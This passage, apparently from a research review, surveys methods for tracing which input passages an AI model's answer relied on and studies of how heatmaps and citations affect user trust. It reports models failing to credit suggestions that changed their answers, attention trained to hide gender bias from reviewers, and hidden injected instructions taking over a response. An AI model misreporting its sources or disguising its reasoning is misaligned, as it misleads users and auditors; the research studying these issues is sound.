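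Results on summaries are less reassuring about larger models. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise pairs of matched documents, one making a claim the model agreed with and the other a conflicting claim. The share of faithful summaries was lower for the conflicting documents, by 7 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 26 in the 70B version, and 32 in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

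That seems to contradict the 99% rate at which the same Claude model followed a false sentence, but many of these documents concerned health misinformation or social bias, where developers train models not to repeat false or harmful claims. Claude often refused to write the summary. Readers can see a refusal, and it isn't an answer from memory. The trend with model size is in the same direction as in the Qwen models, but it can't be used to estimate how often a large model cites a source it ignored.

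Models can also make the opposite mistake and omit a source that changed their answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, included a user's suggestion with each question and asked the model to name anything its answer depended on. They then asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was included, but at most once in the four repeats without it.

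Nine of eleven leading models acknowledged 1% to 31% of the suggestions that changed their answers. The rate was 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17% for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of the suggestions that changed its answer, but it also credited 65% of those that did not. Zhou and colleagues note that a suggestion can strengthen an answer without changing it, so a model may still have used a suggestion that left its answer the same.

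They then trained smaller models to report what the reruns had shown. They tested the models on science questions with passages that argued for a wrong answer. The score averaged the share of influential passages that a model credited and the share of other passages that it left out. Guessing would score 0.50. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, mostly because it stopped crediting passages that had not changed its answer.

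## Reading the source from the model's internal signals

Editing the passages works only for claims that contain a replaceable value, and the model must generate a new answer for each test. Developers would rather identify the source from numbers the model computes while it answers, or from a few extra runs on the existing answer. Estimating how much each part of the input contributed to a given output is called context attribution.

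### Adding up attention

The simplest method adds up the attention weights from the answer's tokens to each passage, averages over all heads and layers, and credits the passage with the largest total. That total depends on the passage's length. Suppose clause 7 has 200 tokens with an average weight of 0.001, and clause 12 has 40 tokens with an average weight of 0.003. Clause 7 then scores 0.20 and clause 12 only 0.12, although each token in clause 12 received three times as much weight on average. Averaging also obscures the signal from the few heads that copy text, because it mixes them with hundreds that do other things.

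How well attention identifies the source depends on the model. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested attribution methods by removing the sentences that each scored highest and measuring how much less likely the original answer became. Summed attention did almost as well as the paper's own method with Llama 3 8B, but poorly with Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. A user can't tell from a heatmap which case applies.

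Even when attention falls on the right text, the answer may not follow it. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) collected answers in which Llama 2 7B had contradicted its documents or added unsupported claims. They identified the part of the document that received the most attention while the model wrote the faulty words. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this part exposed the error.

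The figure shows that an answer can conflict with the text that received the most attention. It does not prove that the passages had no influence, because a model that misreads a passage has still used it. The figure is also hard to judge without a comparison with randomly chosen parts of the document.

### Removing passages at random

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues proposed, treats a passage as a contributor if removing it makes the answer less likely. It has four steps:

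1. Remove a random selection of passages, giving each a one-in-two chance of staying.
2. Compute the probability that the model would give its original answer from what remains.
3. Repeat this 32 times or more, and convert each probability p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the logit from the passages that stayed.

The weighted sum is

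$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here v_i is 1 if passage i stayed and 0 if it was absent, b is a constant, and w_i is the passage's score.

Suppose the model receives clause 7, which gives 30 days for one service, clause 12, which gives 90 days, and a memo that also gives 90 days. It answers "90 days". Three passages allow only eight combinations, so a researcher can try them all. These numbers are invented:

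| Passages kept | Probability of "90 days" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | −4 |
| Clause 7 | 0.007 | −5 |
| Clause 12 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Memo | 0.88 | 2 |
| Clause 12 and memo | 0.88 | 2 |
| Clauses 7 and 12 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Clause 7 and memo | 0.73 | 1 |
| All three | 0.73 | 1 |

When every combination occurs once, the best-fitting score for a passage is the average logit with it minus the average logit without it. For clause 12 that is 1.5 − (−1.5), or 3. The memo also scores 3, and clause 7 scores −1 because it made the answer less likely. Leave-one-out would score both clause 12 and the memo at zero, because if either one is removed from the full set, the model can still get the answer from the other.

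The fit is still approximate because a weighted sum can't express that either source is enough. With b at −2.5, it predicts a logit of 2.5 for all three passages, but the true value is 1.

Real inputs contain many more passages, and usually only a few matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore fit the scores with LASSO, a method that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many to exactly zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

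On question answering and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat summed attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. The comparison partly favors ContextCite, because the researchers judged the scores by removing text, which is also how ContextCite produces them. A separate test is more convincing because the researchers knew what caused the response. They hid instructions in the input that took control of the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

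### Learning how much to trust each head

ContextCite has to start again for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this by using random removals only once, to learn which attention heads are informative. Their method, AT2, gives a passage s the score

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_h \theta_h\,A_h(s)$$

where A_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to the passage, added up over its tokens and averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient θ_h is how much the method relies on that head.

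To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and blocked random parts of each input 32 times. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted how the probability of the answer changed. This takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its weight to clause 12 and 0.1 to clause 7, while another gives 0.1 to clause 12 and 0.8 to clause 7. Averaging the two heads puts clause 7 ahead, at 0.45 to 0.35. If the learned coefficients are 5 for the first head and 0.2 for the second, clause 12 scores 3.02 and clause 7 scores 0.66.

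In one example, Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football match and listed a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging attention over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to the field goals, much as ContextCite did with 256 runs.

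This pattern held more widely. Averaged attention did badly on Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 did about as well as ContextCite did with many runs. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Each model needs its own coefficients, though. The heads with the largest coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but scattered across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

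Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe two limits of using attention weights this way. The scores ignore interactions between parts of the input, so they can't represent the case where either clause 12 or the memo would be enough on its own. Attention also helps produce the probability of every possible next word, not just the one the model writes. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attended to evidence for both, and a passage about dogs may get credit for the word "cat".

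*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a simpler method that uses a single head. In Vicuna, a chat model, the method selects a head that attends almost entirely to the answer's words in the passage. This takes little compute, but it could miss answers that other heads copied, and Lin and colleagues found that the active retrieval heads change from token to token.

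### Comparing outputs with and without the documents

Another approach first identifies which words of the answer depended on the documents at all. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do this with MIRAGE, the method they present in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. At each token of the answer, they use KL divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the documents. They then select the tokens where the difference is unusually large for that answer.

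Suppose the model writes "90" with the documents but would have written "30" without them. MIRAGE then computes how sensitive the difference between the two probabilities is to each token in the documents:

$$a_j=\left\lVert\nabla_{c_j}\bigl(p(90)-p(30)\bigr)\right\rVert$$

Here c_j is the vector for document token j. In one setting, MIRAGE keeps the 5% of document tokens with the highest scores and cites the documents that contain them.

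On 1,144 short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human judgments 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after the researchers tuned its threshold on 142 annotated examples. An entailment checker scored 84.2% with machine translation and 68.0% without it. On longer answers, the researchers compared MIRAGE's citations with the models' own, using an F1 score that combines citation precision and recall. MIRAGE raised the score from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr 7B, but only from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2 7B.

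These tests measure support, not whether MIRAGE identified the document the model used. MIRAGE's untuned threshold is also relative to each answer, so it can select a few tokens even if the documents barely affected any token in the answer.

One of Qi and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to check the result. Zephyr wrote that people can prevent false alarms by entering a code on a keypad, and cited a document that describes how to use a code to stop a siren after it has gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as correct because the document does not support the claim. But Zephyr may have misread the document, in which case the document was the source of the mistake. Nobody tested this by editing or removing the document.

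Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also compare probabilities but need no gradients. They remove one sentence at a time and add up the Jensen-Shannon divergence over the tokens of the answer:

$$\text{JSD}(c_i)=\sum_j \text{JSD}\bigl(P(r_j\mid C,Q)\,\|\,P(r_j\mid C\setminus c_i,Q)\bigr)$$

Here C is the full set of sentences, c_i is the removed sentence, Q is the question, and r_j is token j of the answer. ARC-JSD attributes the answer to the sentence with the highest total. It runs the model once with each sentence removed and once with the full text.

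On three sets of questions and four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, ARC-JSD improved average accuracy by about 10.7% over earlier methods and was up to three times faster. Accuracy is how often a method chose the sentence that the dataset marks as containing the evidence, which may not be the sentence the model used. ARC-JSD has the same weakness as leave-one-out because it removes only one sentence at a time.

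### Separating copying from memory

ReDeEP, a method by Sun, Zang and colleagues, measures retrieval and parametric memory separately. To measure retrieval, it uses attention heads that tend to copy. For each of these heads, it takes the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most, averages their final-layer vectors, and measures how similar the average is to the vector at the token the model is writing. A low score means that either the head attended to the wrong text or the model lost the information later.

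For memory, ReDeEP looks at the feed-forward networks, where other research suggests that models store much of their factual knowledge. It converts the model's vector into next-token probabilities just before and just after one of these networks, then measures the difference. A large change suggests that the network added something from memory. The final score combines the two measures:

$$H=\alpha\sum_{l} P_l-\beta\sum_{h} E_h$$

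P_l is the memory score for layer l, E_h is the retrieval score for head h, and α and β are positive numbers fitted to labelled answers. A high H suggests that the answer contains something the documents do not support.

In Llama 2 7B, retrieval scores were higher for accurate answers than for faulty ones in 1,006 of 1,024 heads. Across three Llama models, ReDeEP separated faulty answers from accurate ones on RAGTruth with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.82 (0.5 is chance). Sun and colleagues also added noise to the copying heads' attention or amplified the selected feed-forward networks tenfold. Both changes reduced the likelihood of accurate answers more than the same changes to neighbouring components did.

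However, the labels record only whether an answer agrees with its documents, so an answer from memory that agrees with them also counts as accurate. ReDeEP's two scores could plausibly distinguish answers drawn from memory from those drawn from the documents, but these results do not test this.

### What triggers a citation

All these methods are meant to find the source of an answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) instead investigated why a model writes a citation marker. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, each with a one-sentence document, and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. When the question was about the capital of Uganda, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." A second prompt replaced this with an unrelated sentence of the same form.

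Once the model had written its answer, they compared its scores for two next tokens, the bracket that opens a citation and the full stop that ends the sentence. They then used activation patching between the two runs and measured how far each patch moved the difference between these scores from its value in one run towards its value in the other.

The strongest early signal came from the name in the question. In the first layer, a feed-forward network changes the vector for "Uganda" in the document, and later components carry that information to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is the same in both prompts, patching the vector at its second "Uganda" was enough to restore or stop the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citation depends partly on the model matching names between the question and the document.

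If the model cited the document because it had used it, the researchers expected the vector at the answer itself, "Kampala", to be critical. That vector collected signals in later layers but was not among the most decisive. In the middle layers, replacing the output of one head in layer 15 with its output from the unrelated run removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. No head could produce a citation alone, and most restored only 10% to 30% of the difference.

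Developers can use these components to change how often the model cites. Multiplying their outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations with little effect on the answers. Reducing the outputs of a related set of components removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. Developers can therefore make a model cite more often without making it rely more on its documents.

The experiments covered one model, and the patching used short documents from a single template. Activation patching identifies individual components but not the paths between them. Van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produced its answers, so their suggestion that answering and citing run in parallel remains a hypothesis. The relevant documents contained both the country's name and the answer, so a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would test the name-matching explanation more directly.

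### Ten methods on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues used the labels from their substitution test to compare ten methods. Each label records whether a claim followed the altered passages or came from memory, so the comparison doesn't depend on anyone judging whether a passage supports a claim. The table gives the average AUROC over six models for eight of the methods.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
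|---|---|
| Change at the disputed token when all passages are absent | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change over the whole sentence (ConSens) | 0.70 |
| Probability of the claim with only the supporting text (sufficiency) | 0.67 |
| Largest effect of removing one passage | 0.61 |
| Effect of removing the supporting text (necessity) | 0.59 |
| Whether the passages support the claim | 0.51 |
| Balance of evidence between memory and passages (TrustMargin) | 0.46 |
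| Change in the whole sentence's probability when all passages are absent | 0.67 |

The best method measures how much removing the passages changes the model's uncertainty at only the disputed token, such as the date. Using Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the change in all the token probabilities at that position worked equally well. Most of the dozen or so tokens in a whole sentence contain no information about where the date came from.

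Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 random removals per claim. Its AUROC was 0.507, no better than chance, though with only 35 claims from memory the plausible range runs from 0.41 to 0.61. This conflicts with Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues' suggestion that ContextCite would show when a model answers from its training by attributing the answer to none of the passages.

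### Contribution and origin

The conflict arises because a passage can make an answer more likely without being its source. Suppose a model has already memorized the 90-day period and gives "90" a probability of 0.90 without any documents. Clause 12 raises that to 0.98. The logit rises from 2.2 to 3.9, so ContextCite would give clause 12 a positive score, although the model would almost certainly have written "90" anyway. The score correctly indicates that the clause contributed, but not whether the answer depended on it.

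The 0.507 comes from a test of whether a method can separate memory from retrieved text. That test doesn't measure whether a method can tell which of several passages mattered, so ContextCite may still be good at choosing between clause 7 and clause 12, as its success with hidden instructions suggests.

The best method in the comparison has a different weakness. It treats a date as likely to have come from memory if the model was confident in that date before reading anything. But in the substitution test, the 7B Qwen model usually followed the altered passages even for facts it could state without them. The method's AUROC was only 0.65 among those facts, compared with 0.81 among facts the model could not state. The method mostly detects whether the model could already state a fact, which only partly indicates whether the model's answer came from memory or from the passages.

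Abbas and colleagues found that the model's confidence in the disputed token, measured with the passages present, gave no useful information about the source. Once the model has read a passage that agrees with its memory, it is confident whether the token came from the passage or from memory.

Their best method is also not ready for practical use. It requires the disputed token to be identified in advance. When they instead scored every number in the 7B model's answers and used the most suspicious one, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Even among the claims the detector ranked most suspicious, at most 45% came from memory in any model, so most warnings would have been false alarms.

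### What calibration adds to attention weights

Abbas and colleagues used their own versions of the published methods, except for ContextCite. They did not run MIRAGE or any other method that reads attention weights or the model's internal vectors, so their finding that confidence is uninformative once the passages are present applies only to output probabilities. Attention heads might carry information about the source that those probabilities lack, but nobody has shown this with AT2 or ReDeEP on the same claims.

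AT2 shows that attention weights can be useful after calibration. Unlike a raw weight, an AT2 score reflects how well each head's attention predicted the effects of removing text in thousands of earlier trials. A high score for clause 12 is therefore a prediction that the answer would become less likely without that clause, and a developer can check this by removing it.

The calibration also determines what the score means. AT2 learns from removals, so its score estimates contribution and could be high for clause 12 even if the model would have answered "90 days" from memory. Researchers could instead fit the coefficients to substitution tests, so that the score predicts whether the answer would change to 60 days if the clause did. That would be closer to what a reader wants to know, but it would need many more labelled claims from memory than the 35 that Abbas and colleagues found in the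 7B model.

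## What readers conclude from highlighted words and citations

Most people who see a heatmap or a citation can't calibrate scores or rerun the model, so they have to judge the answer from what is on the screen. Researchers have tested whether these displays help people understand a model, and whether they make people trust it more than they should.

### Predicting what a model will do

If a heatmap explains a model, people who have studied several heatmaps should be better at predicting the model's output on new texts. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes a test in which crowdworkers tried to learn how a classifier labelled film reviews. Each worker studied 40 reviews with highlighted words, then guessed the classifier's labels for 20 reviews without highlights. Those who had studied attention highlights guessed correctly 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME and 75% for random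 highlights. Workers varied so much that none of these differences was statistically significant.

Film reviews are also a weak test, because anyone who can tell a positive review from a negative one will usually agree with an accurate classifier anyway, so the highlights could not help much.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) mentions a more favourable result by Treviso and Martins, who found attention-based explanations useful when people had to predict a model's output from the explanation alone. But someone who sees only the words "dull" and "waste" can guess that a review is negative without learning how the model used those words.

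Explanations are more useful when they help people predict a model's mistakes. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 students into nine groups and asked them to predict which images a classifier would get right. The five groups that saw heatmaps did not do significantly better than the group that saw no explanation. Students did better with explanations that described what would have to change in an image for the classifier to give a different answer. Despite the paper's title, the heatmaps shaded parts of bird photographs using methods such as LIME and did not show attention weights. With about 20 students per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from heatmaps.

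*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested whether highlighting words, including words chosen by attention weights, helped people do a task themselves. In one experiment, 480 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with ten words highlighted in each review. Words chosen using BERT's attention helped least. Words chosen using LIME on the same model helped more, and words from a simple linear classifier helped most.

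This may have more to do with colour than with the choice of words. Attention weights can't be negative, so those highlights were all blue, while the other two methods marked words in green for genuine and red for fake. In a separate experiment, people who saw the linear classifier's words in blue only did no better than people who saw no highlights. Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. So a heatmap can highlight useful words and still help little if readers can't tell which answer each word supports.

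### Heatmaps that look right

Other studies test only whether a highlight looks reasonable. In *RECAST*, Wright et al. (2021) built a tool that highlights toxic words in online comments. They compared attention and gradient highlights with the words that annotators had flagged in 50 texts, and found that both methods picked out the main toxic words. They preferred attention because it took about 0.1 seconds, versus 1.9 for gradients. These results are evidence that the highlights are plausible, but Wright et al. acknowledge that attention may not explain a model's predictions in some contexts.

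People's ratings of an explanation also don't reliably show whether it is useful. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested LIME and four other methods, and found that people's ratings did not predict whether an explanation helped them work out how the model would respond to an altered input.

Heatmaps can increase people's trust in a classifier even though they don't show how often it is right. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people trusted a classifier about as much when its answer came with a heatmap as when they were told it was roughly 87% accurate.

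A small experiment in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), by Pruthi and colleagues, shows how highlighted words could mislead someone checking a model for bias. Three graduate students saw short biographies that recurrent models had classified as a physician's or a surgeon's. All the models used words that indicated gender, such as "Ms". The students judged whether gender had influenced each prediction, then rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlights captured the model's reasons.

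| Attention shown | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Average rating of the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% | 3.00 |
| Trained to differ from the ordinary weights, by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trained to give gender words little weight | 0% | 2.67 |

The students distrusted the second model's highlights, which usually fell on a single uninformative word. They found the third model's highlights much more convincing because those still emphasised relevant words such as "medicine", and they didn't notice that these highlights hid something.

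Three people are too few to estimate how often this would happen. It is also unclear how many predictions gender affected. A model trained without the gender words was still correct 93.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the ordinary model, so the 66% figure may be too high.

### Citations and stated trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 paid participants ask GPT-4 ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 among participants who saw no citations, 8.10 among those who saw one and 8.17 among those who saw five, so most of the increase came with the first citation.

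None of these citations could have been faithful, because GPT-4 wrote each answer before software searched the web for pages that matched it. For some participants, the software replaced the results with links from other people's questions. The rise in trust therefore did not depend on what the model had used.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but their figures support this only weakly. They estimate that citations raised the trust rating by 0.39 and that making them random lowered it by 0.27, so the rating was 0.13 higher with random citations than with none. Judging by the spread of the ratings, that difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. The true uncertainty is greater, because each person gave ten ratings and those ratings are not independent.

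The gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to interpret. Participants could see where a citation led only by moving the mouse over it, and they did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For the rest, random and relevant citations looked the same. For checking to explain the average drop of 0.27, each checked answer would have had to lose about 2.7 points, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Much of the gap is probably due to chance or to differences between the participants in the two groups.

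People who checked citations tended to give lower ratings. Ding and colleagues think this is because sceptical people are more likely to check, though checking could also reduce trust. Finding a random link did not noticeably lower people's ratings of later answers.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment in March and April 2024 with 4,927 US adults. Participants rated Google's AI answers to nine questions, mostly about public policy. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant increase. Replacing one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one made no significant difference to trust (−0.02 points). The other links in those answers still worked, so this result does not show how people would react if every source were bad.

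Two of the nine answers were inaccurate. The answer on how governments fight inflation listed higher public spending and lower taxes as measures, and cited an article about fighting deflation. The one on adult vaccines gave a much narrower age range for a booster than its source did. Links significantly increased trust in the inflation answer, although its source could have alerted readers to the mistake. They had no significant effect on trust in the vaccine answer.

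### When sources help people judge an answer

Greater trust can be justified, since most answers may be right. A better test than overall trust is whether sources change how people respond to correct answers differently from incorrect ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) made this distinction in an experiment with 308 participants. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, reports that explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

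Participants were also more accurate, at 60.1%, on questions where they clicked a source, though they took longer. They chose whether to click, so the more careful participants may have clicked more. Unlike many real citations, the sources were mostly accurate and relevant.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) also found a benefit. Its chatbot analyses records of how people use websites, and readers can hover over a citation to inspect the calculation behind a claim. In two online experiments, correct claims tended to seem more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. When the software also highlighted inconsistencies between a claim and its calculation, incorrect claims seemed less accurate. Readers did not have to find the inconsistencies themselves, which may explain why the highlighting worked when a bad link in Li and Aral's experiment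 had so little effect.

### Preferring answers with more citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from people who had asked their own questions on a public website. Each voter compared answers from two unnamed models with web search. The researchers estimated how an answer's features affected its chance of winning, using a Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, with one feature, it is

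$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\beta d)}}$$

Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the two models, d is the normalised difference in the feature, and β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If two models were equally strong, a one-unit advantage in normalised citations would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

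For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters seemed to reward both about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues note that these are correlations. Longer answers also won more often, and they tend to contain more claims and therefore more citations of every kind. Some citations in the irrelevant group were close to the topic, including pages from which the model had inferred slightly more than they supported. Votes record which answer someone preferred, not whether they believed it.

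### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes browsing data from 900 US adults. The data cover nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives a fuller analysis. People clicked on a source cited in an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for the type of search.

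The researchers retrieved the result pages again in April to see which had summaries, so some may not match what people saw in March. Also, someone who didn't click a link didn't necessarily believe the summary, since many searches are trivial or need no further reading.

People check references more often in experiments, where they know they are being studied. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that participants checked references most with ChatGPT. Satisfaction was high with most systems, including some with less accurate references.

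| Study | Setting | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* | People's own Google searches | Clicking on a cited source | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Paid participants, own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | User study, ChatGPT | Clicking on a reference | About 12% |
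| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | User study, ChatGPT | Moving the mouse over a reference | About 22% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Experiment with set questions | Clicking on at least one source | 26% of answers with sources |

People vary widely around these averages. In the last study, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one for each of the four answers that had sources.

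### What these experiments leave out

Many participants were students or paid online workers, and the tasks were short. Ding and colleagues' participants took a median of 17 minutes, and Li and Aral's took 11. A study participant who trusts a wrong answer about vaccines loses nothing, whereas a patient might check more carefully or be too worried to check at all. Both studies also measured trust with ratings, and people may rate an answer highly without acting on it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* leaves open whether citations lead to better decisions in realistic work.

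The research on heatmaps is older and mostly concerns classifiers, while the research on citations concerns chatbots and search. None of these experiments showed the same people both heatmaps and citations for the same answers, so they don't establish which increases trust more.

### What the ability to check is worth

Readers can check a citation without access to the model, which they can't do with an attention map. Audits have found unsupported citations to be common, but at the measured rates, few readers benefit directly from being able to check. Suppose 1,000 people each receive an answer with five citations, one of which does not support its claim. If 1% of them open one source at random, about two of those ten people will open the bad one. At the 26% rate from the experiment, about 52 would. They would still have to read the page closely enough to notice the problem.

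The average rate of checking matters less if people check sources when the stakes are high. An employee might ignore the sources for a restaurant's opening hours but read clause 12 before ending a contract. The browsing data can't show whether people do this, because they don't include what was at stake in each search. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that people instead check answers they already doubt. If so, they would be least likely to check convincing mistakes.

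One careful reader can also help others, for example by reporting an error in a company's documents. Reporting errors helps less with chatbots than with newspapers, because a chatbot often writes a new answer for each person, so correcting one answer may not help anyone else. Auditors can still use the links to sources to measure how often a system cites badly, even if ordinary users never open them.

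Readers might check citations more often if it took less effort. People in the 2026 chatbot study moved the mouse over references more often than they clicked on them, so more readers would probably see a quoted passage beside the claim than would open a link. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, hovering revealed only a web address, which is rarely enough to tell whether the page supports the claim.
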